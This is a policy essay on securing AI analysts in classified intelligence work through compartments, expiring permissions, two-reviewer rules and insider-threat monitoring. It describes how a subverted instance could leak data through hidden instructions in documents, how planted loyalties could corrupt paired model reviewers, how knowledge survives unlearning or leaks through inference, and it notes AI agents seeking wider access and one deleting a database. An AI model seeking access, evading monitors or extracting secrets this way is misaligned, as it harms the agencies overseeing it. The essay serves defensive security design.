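A model can hold information in its weights, in its working context (the text in front of it during the current task), in memory and logs that last between tasks, and in databases it can search.

| Place | Who can grant access | Can the agency revoke it? | How to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whoever chooses the training data | Not reliably, short of returning to an earlier version | Training records, and tests that try to draw the material out |
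| Working context | The officer or program that puts a document in front of the model | Yes, by ending the session | A complete record of the text sent to the model |
| Stored memory and logs | The people who run the system | Mostly, but backups and paraphrases can survive | Marked facts planted in memory, then searched for after deletion |
| Searchable databases | The owner of each body of reporting | Yes, at once | Trial searches from the model's own account, and access logs |

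Databases are the easiest to control. The search program should limit results to what the requesting officer may see or what the task needs, whichever is narrower, before any text reaches the model. If the model instead has an account that can read everything and is asked to withhold what the officer may not see, that recreates the Teixeira problem.

Search indexes need the same protection as the documents they cover. Many of them store each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) reconstructed 92% of short passages exactly from their embeddings. An index that covers twelve compartments is therefore close to a copy of the documents in all twelve.

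An AI analyst's working context has no human equivalent. The model no longer has the documents once the session ends, whereas an officer who reads a cable on Monday still remembers it on Friday. The agency must still check that the software running the model has not kept a temporary copy to save time. Any summary the model has already written also remains after the session, and it may contain a detail its readers should not have.

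Memory is riskier because the system can write a note in one compartment and read it in another. A note that paraphrases a cable may also lack its markings, so a search for marked text would miss it. The simplest precaution is a separate memory for each compartment. Logs need the same separation, because one log of everything an AI analyst read across twelve compartments would be among the most sensitive files in the building. An agency cannot just delete its logs, because investigators and records law may require it to keep them.

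### Access that grows over time

Employees tend to collect access as they move between jobs, because nobody cancels their old permissions. Martin and Mercer use the cybersecurity term for this, privilege creep, and expect it in AI systems too. An AI system might even persuade a manager that it needs wider access to do its job, and this need not involve scheming. A model that reports "I could not complete the task because I lack permission to read this folder" may be right, and a busy manager will often respond by granting it.

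The number of systems makes this harder to police. By July 2026 the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), and the department planned to take it to higher classification levels. Reviewing each agent's access for ten minutes once a year would take about 16,700 hours, the full-time work of roughly nine people. The department could staff that, but agents can change much more often than once a year.

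Giving an agent's permissions an expiry date would work better than reviewing them. Need-to-know attaches to a task, so the permissions can lapse when the task ends, and anyone who wants them extended has to ask. The agency should clear the agent's memory at the same time, or the agent will lose access to the folder but keep what it learned there. This is easier with an AI agent than with a person, who can put off a debriefing as Montes did.

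AI control protocols closely resemble this layer when they restrict a model's data and tools but, unlike need-to-know, they do not require the model to have been found trustworthy first.

### Training on classified material

Until at least March 2026, AI models on US classified networks could process classified data but were not trained on it. That month MIT Technology Review, citing a defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train models on such data. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the training would happen in secure facilities, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it. The Pentagon intended to test the models on unclassified data first. The training would produce separate military versions of commercial models, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly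 plans to train AI models*.

Later reports suggest some progress. In July the contractor Leidos and the cloud company CoreWeave announced a service for training and fine-tuning models in data centres accredited for compartmented information (ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos, CoreWeave Partner on Secure AI for National Security Missions*). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was deploying frontier models tuned for military use. But this tuning could rely entirely on unclassified manuals, and these accounts do not confirm that anyone has trained a model on compartmented reporting.

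Training a model on compartmented reporting would be the hardest case for need-to-know. An agency can attach a permission to a document but not to a fact in the weights, because training spreads what a model learns across billions of numbers that also serve other purposes. The executive order's definition of access includes the opportunity to gain knowledge. Anyone who can question a model trained on twelve compartments has at least that opportunity for all twelve, so on a strict reading every user needs admission to all of them. The order also lets an agency require its consent before others pass on its reporting, and training a shared model on that reporting arguably passes it to every user at once.

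In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word. In ordinary use, the model had seemed to reproduce very little. Developers have since worked on the problem, but the experiment shows that a model's output in normal conversation is poor evidence of what it has memorized.

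Training compartmented material into a model also makes it harder to change suppliers. According to Vincent, the Pentagon expected to move all of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. If an agency making such a move had trained secrets into the old supplier's model, it would have to train the replacement on the same secrets and account for every copy of the old weights, whereas reports kept in a database could stay where they were.

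There is still a reasonable case for some training, because a database can supply a fact but is less good at teaching a model to read a particular intercept operator's shorthand or recognise a tired source's habits of exaggeration. An agency could train models in these skills on widely shared material and keep compartmented facts in databases. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think this can work. The researchers removed text about biological threats from the training data of several models. The filtered models resisted long attempts to teach them the missing material through further training, yet they could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt. That ability is a weakness for people worried about bioweapons, but an intelligence agency would want its models to have it.

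### Models that enforce permissions

Some researchers try to build permissions into the model. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions on a restricted subject only when the prompt contains a secret key. The knowledge stays in the weights, and the key affects only whether the model reveals it. This should not count as a compartment, because it is like telling an officer everything and asking him to be discreet.

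A stronger design puts each body of data into its own removable part. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) trains a small add-on set of weights for each group of documents and loads only the sets that the user may have. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, uses larger components that data owners train separately and can leave out when the model runs. If a compartment's component is absent, its data cannot affect the answer, provided that nobody used the data to train any other part. Twelve components can also serve any of 4,095 combinations of compartments, which would otherwise each need a separate model.

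An agency would still have to test the result. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much better a model performs on a restricted subject with the right permissions than without them. Even if the gap is wide, some material could still be getting through, so the agency should also compare the model without permissions against one that never saw the material. If both score 20% on questions about the compartment, the barrier is probably working, but if the model without permissions scores 30% to the other's 20%, something is leaking. All of this work used public data. Loading several components together also puts their compartments back into a single instance.

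### Removing what a model has learned

An agency that has trained a model on a compartment's material can try to remove that material through unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. Most methods stop the model from answering the relevant questions. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether they also remove the knowledge. They retrained the model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, then tested it on others that nobody could guess from the first group. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy, so most of the knowledge had still been there after unlearning.

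The material can even come back by accident. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect of compressing a model by storing each weight less precisely to save memory. Before compression, models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their general ability retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. After heavy compression, they retained 83%. A technician who compressed a model just to run it on cheaper hardware could restore compartmented knowledge without realizing it.

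Later methods work better but need more computing power. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first suppressed the knowledge in one model, then trained a partly or wholly reset model to imitate it. The new model learned the behaviour but little of the suppressed knowledge. On simple test tasks, this method was as robust as retraining from scratch on clean data and used 60% to 80% of the computing power.

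An agency should therefore assume that it cannot remove compartmented material from a model's weights. If it trains a model on such material, it should keep the last version from before that training, since that is the only one it knows to be free of the material.

### Inference across compartments

Even perfect control over which documents a model can read does not limit what it can work out from them. Security officers already face this problem with people. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something sensitive that none of them reveals alone.

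*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration in a language model. The researchers replaced Paris's name with the label "City 50337" and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements of its distance from other cities. No single statement identifies the city. One distance places it somewhere on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third usually shows which point is correct. The trained models could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, such as what people eat there, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again. So removing every mention of a secret from the training data may not prevent a model from learning it. But the researchers found the effect unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns.

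In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) later trained models on pairs of invented facts, such as who someone's spouse is and where that spouse was born. When the two facts appeared in separate documents, the models did no better than chance at combining them in a direct answer, but they did well when they could reason in writing first. Current models routinely do this, so the limitation offers an agency little protection.

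*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the compartment problem. The researchers trained a model on 90 harmless personal details, such as a taste for Wagner, each of which fitted Adolf Hitler but could also have fitted many others. The model put them together and began to answer as Hitler. An inspector checking the details one at a time would have had no reason to reject any of them.

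A model can also make such connections without training, by comparing documents in its working context. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues gave a system two collections of writing by or about people under pseudonyms and had it match those who appeared in both. At best, it found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none. Intelligence agencies similarly hide sources behind code names, and two compartments may use different code names for the same source.

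Before granting access, an agency can test whether a model can work out a withheld fact from the fragments it would be allowed to see. The agency gives the model those fragments, asks it a few hundred times to identify the fact, and compares the results with those of a model that has no fragments. If the fragments raise the success rate from 2% to 40%, they are more sensitive than their markings suggest, for human readers as well. The agency cannot test everything, because twelve compartments have 66 possible pairs and 220 possible groups of three, and someone who knows the secret has to write each test.

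### Twelve compartments and one subverted instance

In this example, a service's AI analysts cover twelve compartments. An attacker subverts one instance, perhaps through instructions hidden in a document, and obtains everything it can reach. The table below shows how many compartments are exposed and how many of the 66 pairs of compartments at least one instance can compare. The second count is a rough measure of how much all-source analysis (work that draws on every kind of reporting) remains possible.

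| Arrangement | Compartments exposed | Pairs that an instance can compare |
|---|---|---|
| One shared instance | 12 | 66 |
| Four isolated instances with three compartments each | 3 | 12 |
| Twelve isolated instances | 1 | 0 |
| Twelve isolated instances of a model trained on all twelve | Up to 12 | Up to 66 |

The last row gives twelve as a maximum because a model does not remember everything in its training data, and an attacker may not manage to extract what it does remember. But the agency cannot tell how much is recoverable, so it has to plan for twelve. The separate databases and memories protect only the reporting that arrived after training.

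Isolation reduces what each successful attack exposes, but it does not make a successful attack less likely. If the reporting in each of the 12 compartments has an independent 1% chance per year of carrying a successful attack, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, in every row of the table. If the isolated instances share a defect that lets one attack work on all of them, isolation reduces exposure by less than the table suggests.

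Isolation can also keep information from analysts who need it. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report criticised excessive compartmentation and wanted "need to share" to replace need-to-know. The CIA had learned in January 2000 that the future hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar held a US visa, and in March that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Neither man went on a watchlist until August 2001. Late that month an FBI analyst told a criminal investigator in New York that he could not join the search for Mihdhar. The Commission found that she had misunderstood the rules, which would have let him help. Restrictions can therefore stop people from sharing even what the rules allow, and a model trained to be cautious about compartments might make the same mistake thousands of times a day.

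The wider sharing that followed also gave analysts access to material they didn't need. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 State Department cables from a shared network, most of them unrelated to her work. The executive order requires a need-to-know, but it also requires agencies to make information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who qualify.

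ODNI's *ICD 906* describes a compromise that agencies already use for people. A "portfolio" gives a group working on one topic or region access to a common set of restricted programmes. The second row of the table is a version of this for models. This grouping keeps only 12 of the 66 pairs, but an agency that groups its compartments sensibly will keep the pairs most likely to matter. An instance working on one country's missile programme should probably read the intercepts and the satellite reporting together, and it rarely needs the counter-narcotics files.

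For the remaining pairs, an agency could give a model brief access. An officer admitted to all twelve compartments remains a risk for life, but an instance of a model with no compartmented training could be given access to all twelve for a single question, return its answer to one officer cleared for the result, and then end, leaving no memory behind. A successful attack while it ran would still expose all twelve compartments, so it should have no means of sending anything elsewhere. But it might run for ten minutes a week, and the agency would have to protect it only during that time.

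## Requiring a second reviewer to agree

Isolation limits how much an AI analyst can leak, but it does not stop the analyst from doing harm with material it is allowed to read. It could send a misleading brief to a minister, or release a detail to readers who should not have it. An agency can apply the two-person rule to such acts, so that none goes ahead until a second reviewer agrees. The rule helps only if the reviewer catches what the analyst got wrong, which is doubtful when both are copies of the same model.

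### What the rule requires of people

The strictest version of the two-person rule applies to nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires that at least two authorised people be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Both must be able to detect "incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task, so a guard who cannot tell a routine adjustment from sabotage does not count as the second person.

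The Air Force's nuclear safety instruction (2023) requires each member of the pair to be certified by a programme that screens people for reliability, complete the training and be assigned to the task. If one does something wrong, the other must act immediately to stop it. They keep watching each other until authorised people relieve them or they have secured the weapon. The places where this applies are called "no-lone zones". Anyone who learns that a person has been alone in one with a chance to tamper must report it, even if nothing seems to be missing or broken.

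The Air Force also forbids certain pairings. Two people who both hold only interim certificates may not form a team, presumably because neither has finished the checks that would justify trusting them to watch the other. People with access to Sigma 14 data, which covers ways someone might set off a weapon without authority, may not join a team that can reach the weapons. At some launch sites, the maintenance crew secures a door with two locks, and no crew member may know both combinations.

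An older Air Force instruction applies a similar rule, "two-person integrity", to every top-secret cryptographic key and to the equipment that generates such keys. The training text *Two-Person Integrity* describes safes with two combination locks, so that nobody can open the safe alone. The rule spread more widely across intelligence networks after Edward Snowden, a system administrator, copied large numbers of NSA files. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, told Congress in June 2013 that the agency was introducing a two-person rule for its administrators.

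Intelligence analysis has no real equivalent of the nuclear two-person rule. Supervisors and colleagues review an analyst's draft, but nobody sits beside her while she decides which cables to use. A model that checks another model's finished brief does the supervisor's job. To meet the nuclear standard, it would need permission to read the same reporting, and it would have to receive the source documents and a record of what the first model found and discarded. It would also need the power to hold the brief until it agreed. A review after release may still find a problem, but it is a form of monitoring.

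All these versions of the rule assume that the two people will not fail or defect together. There is some reason to believe this of people, because a foreign service that wants to corrupt a pair has to recruit both, and the second person may report the approach. But the assumption is hard to quantify. The Department of Defense limits the chance that faulty components cause a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, but it sets no numerical limit on the chance that two people fail or defect together.

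### When more people reduce security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make a facility less secure. He gave three reasons:

- Common-mode error, which is close to what engineers call common-cause failure, occurs when the backup shares a weakness with the thing it backs up or introduces a new danger of its own. An added guard may be a thief.
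- Social shirking occurs when each guard relies on the others to stay alert.
- Overcompensation occurs when managers feel safer because they have a backup and so take bigger risks.

The murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in October 1984 shows that a second guard offers no protection when both guards share a grievance and defect together. Two of her bodyguards, Beant Singh and Satwant Singh, shot her. Both were Sikhs, and they killed her in revenge for the army's assault that June on the Golden Temple, Sikhism's holiest shrine.

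Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, described harmful effects of adding guards beyond those Sagan identified, such as damage to guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. He cited interviews suggesting that such effects had appeared at some American nuclear power plants. But he pointed out that these arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and that adding guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. The simulation tested whether Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but it could not show how often these problems occur at real sites.

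Simple arithmetic shows how Sagan's first point applies to secrets. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 cleared people is a spy, and that spies are randomly distributed. The chance that both members of a pair are spies is one in a million, so requiring two approvals is excellent protection against an unauthorised release. But the second reviewer also has to read the material. The chance that at least one of the two is a spy, who can memorise it as Montes did, is about 1 in 500, which makes a quiet leak about twice as likely as with one reviewer. These odds are a good reason to use the rule for acts such as releasing or deleting material or changing permissions, and to give the second reviewer only the reporting it needs to judge the act. The Pentagon likewise keeps the number of people working on a nuclear weapon to the minimum that the operation allows.

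The other two problems could easily appear with AI analysts. An officer who knows that a second model has checked a draft may read it less carefully, and a manager who knows this may give both models access to another compartment.

### Bribery with one official and with two

Organisations that fight corruption often recommend the "four-eyes principle", under which two officials must decide jointly. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it with 192 participants at the University of Munich, who kept the same partners for ten rounds. In each round, a client could send an official up to 12 units of play money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the money, keep it and do nothing in return, or keep it and grant a corrupt favour. The favour cost the official 4 units, earned the client 16 and took 24 from other people. In two sessions, that loss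 came out of a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

In half the sessions, two officials had to decide together. Each chose separately, and if they disagreed, each learned the other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange text messages for one minute. If they never agreed, the less corrupt choice prevailed, so an honest official always had a veto.

Single officials completed a corrupt deal 25% of the time. Pairs did so 47% of the time when each official received the full bribe, and 42% of the time when they had to split it.

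If two officials, each willing to complete a deal 25% of the time, had decided independently, both would have agreed only about 6% of the time. Even if their decisions had always matched, the rate would have been only 25%. The higher figures mean that deciding together changed what the officials were willing to do. Schikora analysed their messages and concluded that arguments about profit had crowded out concern for others.

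The experiment does not show that two intelligence officers are more likely to sell secrets than one. The players faced no risk of detection and earned about €14 on average. A deal also counted as failed if the official took the bribe and gave nothing in return, so pairs may have scored higher partly because they were better at keeping their side of the bargain. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the pair on the briber's side instead. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the players met repeatedly. The evidence is therefore mixed, and all of it comes from games.

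The Munich result suggests that a veto protects little if the person who holds it can be persuaded not to use it. Each reviewer should therefore record a verdict before seeing the other's. This is easy to arrange with models, and more important if the models are copies that might coordinate.

### How shared misses weaken a pair

Suppose that each of two reviewers passes a bad product with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one reviewer's miss gives no information about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same products. The chance that both miss is:

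*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The *p*² is the chance for independent reviewers, and the rest is what their shared weaknesses add.

| Correlation *r* | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

In the middle row, with reviewers who each miss 10%, the second reviewer catches only 36% of the bad products the first passed, whereas an independent reviewer would catch 90%. Correlation raises the joint miss rate proportionally more when the reviewers are good. At a correlation of 0.6, two reviewers who each miss 1% will both miss a bad product about 60 times as often as an independent pair would, compared with about six times as often for reviewers who each miss 10%. An agency that buys better models without reducing the correlation gets much less from the second reviewer than it might expect.

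If the reviewers have different miss rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula becomes *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). For example, a model that misses 10% and a person who misses 20% together miss 3.2% if the correlation between them is 0.1. Two copies of the model with a correlation of 0.6 together miss 6.4%, even though each copy misses less than the person does. The formula also applies when one model writes and another reviews, with *p*₁ as the chance that the writer produces a bad product and *p*₂ as the chance that the reviewer would pass it.

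An agency can measure *r* for any pair of reviewers it is considering. It could plant a flaw in each of 1,000 products and have both reviewers check them all. If each misses 100 flaws, independent reviewers would have about 10 misses in common. If they have 55 in common, *r* is 0.5. The planted flaws should include omitted reports and leaked details as well as wrong dates, since *r* may differ by type of flaw.

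This test measures only ordinary mistakes. If someone has planted a loyalty to a foreign government in a model, two copies of that model will both tend to approve a brief slanted in that government's favour, even if they rarely make the same mistake about dates.

### Programs and models that fail together

Engineers found long ago that people working separately can still make the same mistakes. In the 1970s and 1980s, some proposed having several teams write the same critical program and combining the versions' outputs by vote, because they expected the teams to make different errors. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for deciding whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, all from the same specification. Knight and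 Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million simulated cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once. Later analysis found that some of the programs that failed together contained quite different mistakes, because certain cases were hard and the students went wrong on them in different ways.

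Language models show a similar pattern. Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and on screening job applicants. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. The overlap was larger for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. More accurate models also overlapped more, even when different companies had made them.

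Some of this overlap may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some questions are harder than others, and that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and better models may choose them more often. The overlap would still concern an agency, because intelligence reporting also has hard cases and plausible wrong answers.

The 60% figure describes how often two models agree when both are wrong, so it is not a value for *r* in the formula above, which describes how often they are wrong on the same item. The difference matters when both models answer a question before either sees the other's answer, because an error then gets through only if both are wrong in the same way. If each is wrong 10% of the time and *r* is 0.6, both are wrong 6.4% of the time. If they agree in 60% of those cases, about 3.8% of answers will be wrong with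 no disagreement to alert a reader. The agency loses that warning if the second model only reads the first one's answer and approves or rejects it.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues had AI models grade each other's answers. They measured the similarity between models by how much their mistakes overlapped, correcting for accuracy. One judge, a version of Google's Gemma 2, graded about 8,700 answers from most of the 38 other models in its set. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' actual accuracy. The researchers also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable.

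Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. If the trend has continued, the much stronger models of 2026 may share more of their errors. But neither study used anything like intelligence summaries, so an agency should measure how often its own pair of models share errors before relying on any published figure.

### A model's preference for its own text

A model that reviews a copy's work may favour that work as well as repeat its mistakes. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models score summaries of news articles written by themselves, other models and people. The models tended to favour their own. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries about 74% of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the models' preference for it grew roughly in proportion.

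Models may favor their own writing because it is predictable to them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that models gave higher scores than people did to text that was predictable to the model, whoever had written it. If predictability is the main cause, removing the author's name from a draft will not help much, and a model closely related to the drafting model may show the same bias.

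A model that prefers its own work can also be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But when the stronger models were wrong, they were more likely to stand by the error. Having the judge reason at length before giving a verdict reduced the problem. An agency should require this of any AI reviewer, since it adds little expense.

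### Which two reviewers to pair

An agency has three practical ways to put a second reviewer beside an AI analyst.

| Pairing | What the two still share | Main cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two instances of one model | Weights, training and any planted loyalty | About twice the computing | Catching random slips |
| Models from different suppliers | Much of their training text, perhaps a base model, and the documents they read | A second audit and a second supplier to trust | Routine review of products in bulk |
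| A person and a model | Whatever the model chose to show the person | Staff time | Acts that are hard to undo |

Using two instances of one model saves the agency the expense of auditing a second set of weights. A model's answers vary somewhat from run to run, so the second instance may get a date right that the first got wrong. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they did correct when a user supplied the same text. The reviewer should therefore be a fresh instance that receives the draft as somebody else's work, without the first instance's notes. Even so, a foreign service that successfully tampers with the weights corrupts both instances at once. The main reason for trusting a pair of people, that the service would have to recruit each of them, therefore doesn't apply.

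Pairing models from different suppliers, as Martin and Mercer suggest, makes tampering harder. An attacker who had planted a loyalty in one company's model would have to plant it in the other's too, and the second attempt might fail or be discovered. But the two models may still share a lineage, and a model trained on another's output may pick up some of its traits. The agency should compare the lineage records of both models, then measure *r*.

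Both models also read the same reporting, so instructions that an attacker hides in a cable may mislead both, even if different developers built them. Giving the models different instructions, or showing the reviewer only the passages that support each claim, may reduce this risk, but a reviewer that sees only those passages cannot look for omissions.

Using a second supplier adds more than computing costs. The agency needs another file, another audit of weights and another set of re-checks, and it has to let another company's product read compartmented material. The arrangement also works only while both suppliers stay. The Pentagon's plan to move its classified work off Anthropic's models shows how quickly an agency can lose a supplier. If the agency then uses a copy of the remaining model to review that model's work, it loses most of the protection, even though the procedure looks the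 same.

AI control protocols also use second reviewers and depend on the same independence between them.

### Human review of machine drafts

A human officer should be the best second reviewer of a model's work, because she has far less in common with the model than another model does. She did not learn from the same training data, and nobody can make her disloyal by editing a file of weights. However, she often works from the model's draft, and people rely on machines' suggestions more than they realise.

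The effect is well documented. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to give a prompt, those students missed 41% of the events, compared with 3% for students who had no computer. Omission is a similar problem in intelligence, because a reader who expects the model to bring up all the important reports may stop looking for them.

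Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

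We can use those figures to estimate how often both members of a pair would be wrong. Suppose the suggestion is wrong 10% of the time. If an experienced radiologist were as accurate on the images with wrong suggestions as on the others, both would be wrong about 1.8% of the time. At the measured rate, both are wrong about 5.5% of the time. Her judgment is mostly no longer independent of the suggestion, even though she has different training, a different employer and a different kind of brain.

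Pairing people with AI can still be worthwhile. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Reviewing a brief for release is such a task.

Time is the other constraint. An officer might receive one page that a model has drawn from 400 cables. If the page makes ten claims and she spends five minutes checking each against its source, she needs 50 minutes. To check for omissions, she would have to read the cables, which would take more than 13 hours at two minutes each. She could read a random 40 of them in 80 minutes, but she would have only a 10% chance of finding a single important cable that the model left out.

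Before seeing the draft, a model from another supplier can read all 400 cables and list the ones it would have used. The officer then reads the cables on which the two models disagree. She will still miss anything that both models overlooked, so she should also read a few cables chosen at random.

No agency could have a second person review everything an AI analyst does. If copies of the analyst handle a million tasks a year and an officer spends only 15 minutes on each, the reviews take 250,000 hours, the full-time work of about 135 people. The nuclear two-person rule is workable partly because it covers few operations. An agency could similarly require human review only for a short list of acts: publishing a key judgment, sending material outside its compartment, deleting records, or widening a model's access. Such a rule would have prohibited the blanket permission that let an AI agent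 delete PocketOS's database.

For the most important judgments, the officer should write down her own view before she opens the model's draft. This takes time, and she may resent doing work the model was meant to save her, but it is the only arrangement discussed here that prevents the model's errors from shaping her first opinion.

Managers also need to know whether reviewers are still reading. Airport security services test staff who watch X-ray screens for hours by adding images of fictional weapons to the scans of real bags. An agency could similarly mix practice drafts containing known errors into the review queue and count how many errors the officers catch, with a safeguard to pull back any draft whose errors they miss. If a team catches nine in ten after training and four in ten six months later, it probably has too much to read, and the agency should cut the queue before it counts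 those officers as a second reviewer again.

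## Monitoring an AI analyst for insider behaviour

An agency can assign a second reviewer to only a short list of acts. An AI analyst does thousands of other things in a day, such as searching databases, opening cables and leaving reports out of summaries, and nobody approves these in advance. Agencies have the same problem with human employees, and they deal with it by recording what people do on classified networks, encouraging colleagues to report anything odd, and opening an inquiry when something looks wrong.

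### How the human programme works

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, the year after Chelsea Manning copied the State Department cables. The order told every agency with classified networks to run an insider-threat programme, and it created the National Insider Threat Task Force to set common rules. The White House issued the task force's minimum standards in November 2012. They require an agency to:

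- name a senior official to run the programme;
- give programme staff access to relevant security, personnel and counterintelligence records;
- monitor what users do on classified networks;
- train employees to recognise and report worrying behaviour.

User activity monitoring software typically records which files a person opens, prints, copies and sends. It raises an alert when someone breaks a fixed rule or departs from a usual pattern. *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), from INSA, a US trade association for the intelligence industry, describes building that pattern from log-in habits and file access. It also warns that the software can misread behaviour, and that acting on an alert before a person has checked it can damage reputations.

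A programme analyst who receives an alert, or a report from a colleague, first looks for an innocent explanation. If an officer on the Iran desk suddenly opens files on Brazil, for example, her supervisor may confirm that she has a new assignment. If nobody can explain the activity, the analyst compares it with the officer's other records. The office then closes the matter, offers her help, limits her access or refers her to investigators. A 1994 law, passed after Aldrich Ames's arrest, requires an agency to tell the FBI immediately if secrets may have reached a foreign power. The co-worker's report on Ana Montes never reached the FBI.

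### Why motive and stress predict so little

These programmes draw on theories about why people betray their organisations. The oldest is a list of four motives: money, ideology, coercion and ego. Later models add a sequence of events. In Paul Martin's textbook, as summarised by CREST, a British research centre on security threats, insider behaviour develops from a person's characteristics, outside pressures, a trigger event and an opportunity. For example, an officer with a strong sense of entitlement might cope for years, then lose a promotion during a divorce and start copying files.

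Practitioners admit that such signs are weak predictors. Many people have debts or a bad divorce, and CREST stresses in its summary that most of them will never become harmful insiders. It also calls the number of known cases a bad measure of the risk, because that number depends on how well an organisation detects them. Lists of warning signs have the same problem, since they are based mostly on insiders whom agencies caught. Montes showed her supervisors none of the signs on their list.

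The summary also rejects the idea that insiders are "rotten apples" in a sound workforce, because conditions at work and at home help produce them. This criticism applies to AI better than most of the psychology does.

### Which indicators carry over

The table sorts common indicators of insider behaviour by whether they would be useful for monitoring an AI analyst. The sorting is a judgment because nobody has published a tested list for classified work.

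| Indicator | What it can reveal about a person | What it can reveal about an AI analyst | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches outside the task | Curiosity or theft | Drift from the task, or planted instructions | Carries over |
| Attempts to widen access | Preparation for theft | Attempts to get round a restriction | Carries over |
| Concealment | Awareness of wrongdoing | Altered records or disguised activity, whatever the cause | Carries over |
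| Debt or unexplained wealth | A motive, or payment | Nothing | Vanishes |
| Grievance | A motive | Nothing reliable, even if the model writes angry text | Vanishes |
| Foreign travel | Contact with a foreign service | Nothing | Vanishes |
| Written reasoning | No equivalent | Sometimes a plan or a doubt | New |
| Complete action log | No equivalent, since much happens away from the computer | Every document opened and every tool used | New |

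The insider-threat indicators that carry over from human officers to AI models all concern conduct. They may work better on a model, because the agency knows which task it assigned and can compare each search with that task. When an officer searches beyond her task, it is hard to tell whether she is curious or showing initiative, but a model assigned to summarise shipping reports has no obvious reason to search for the names of human sources.

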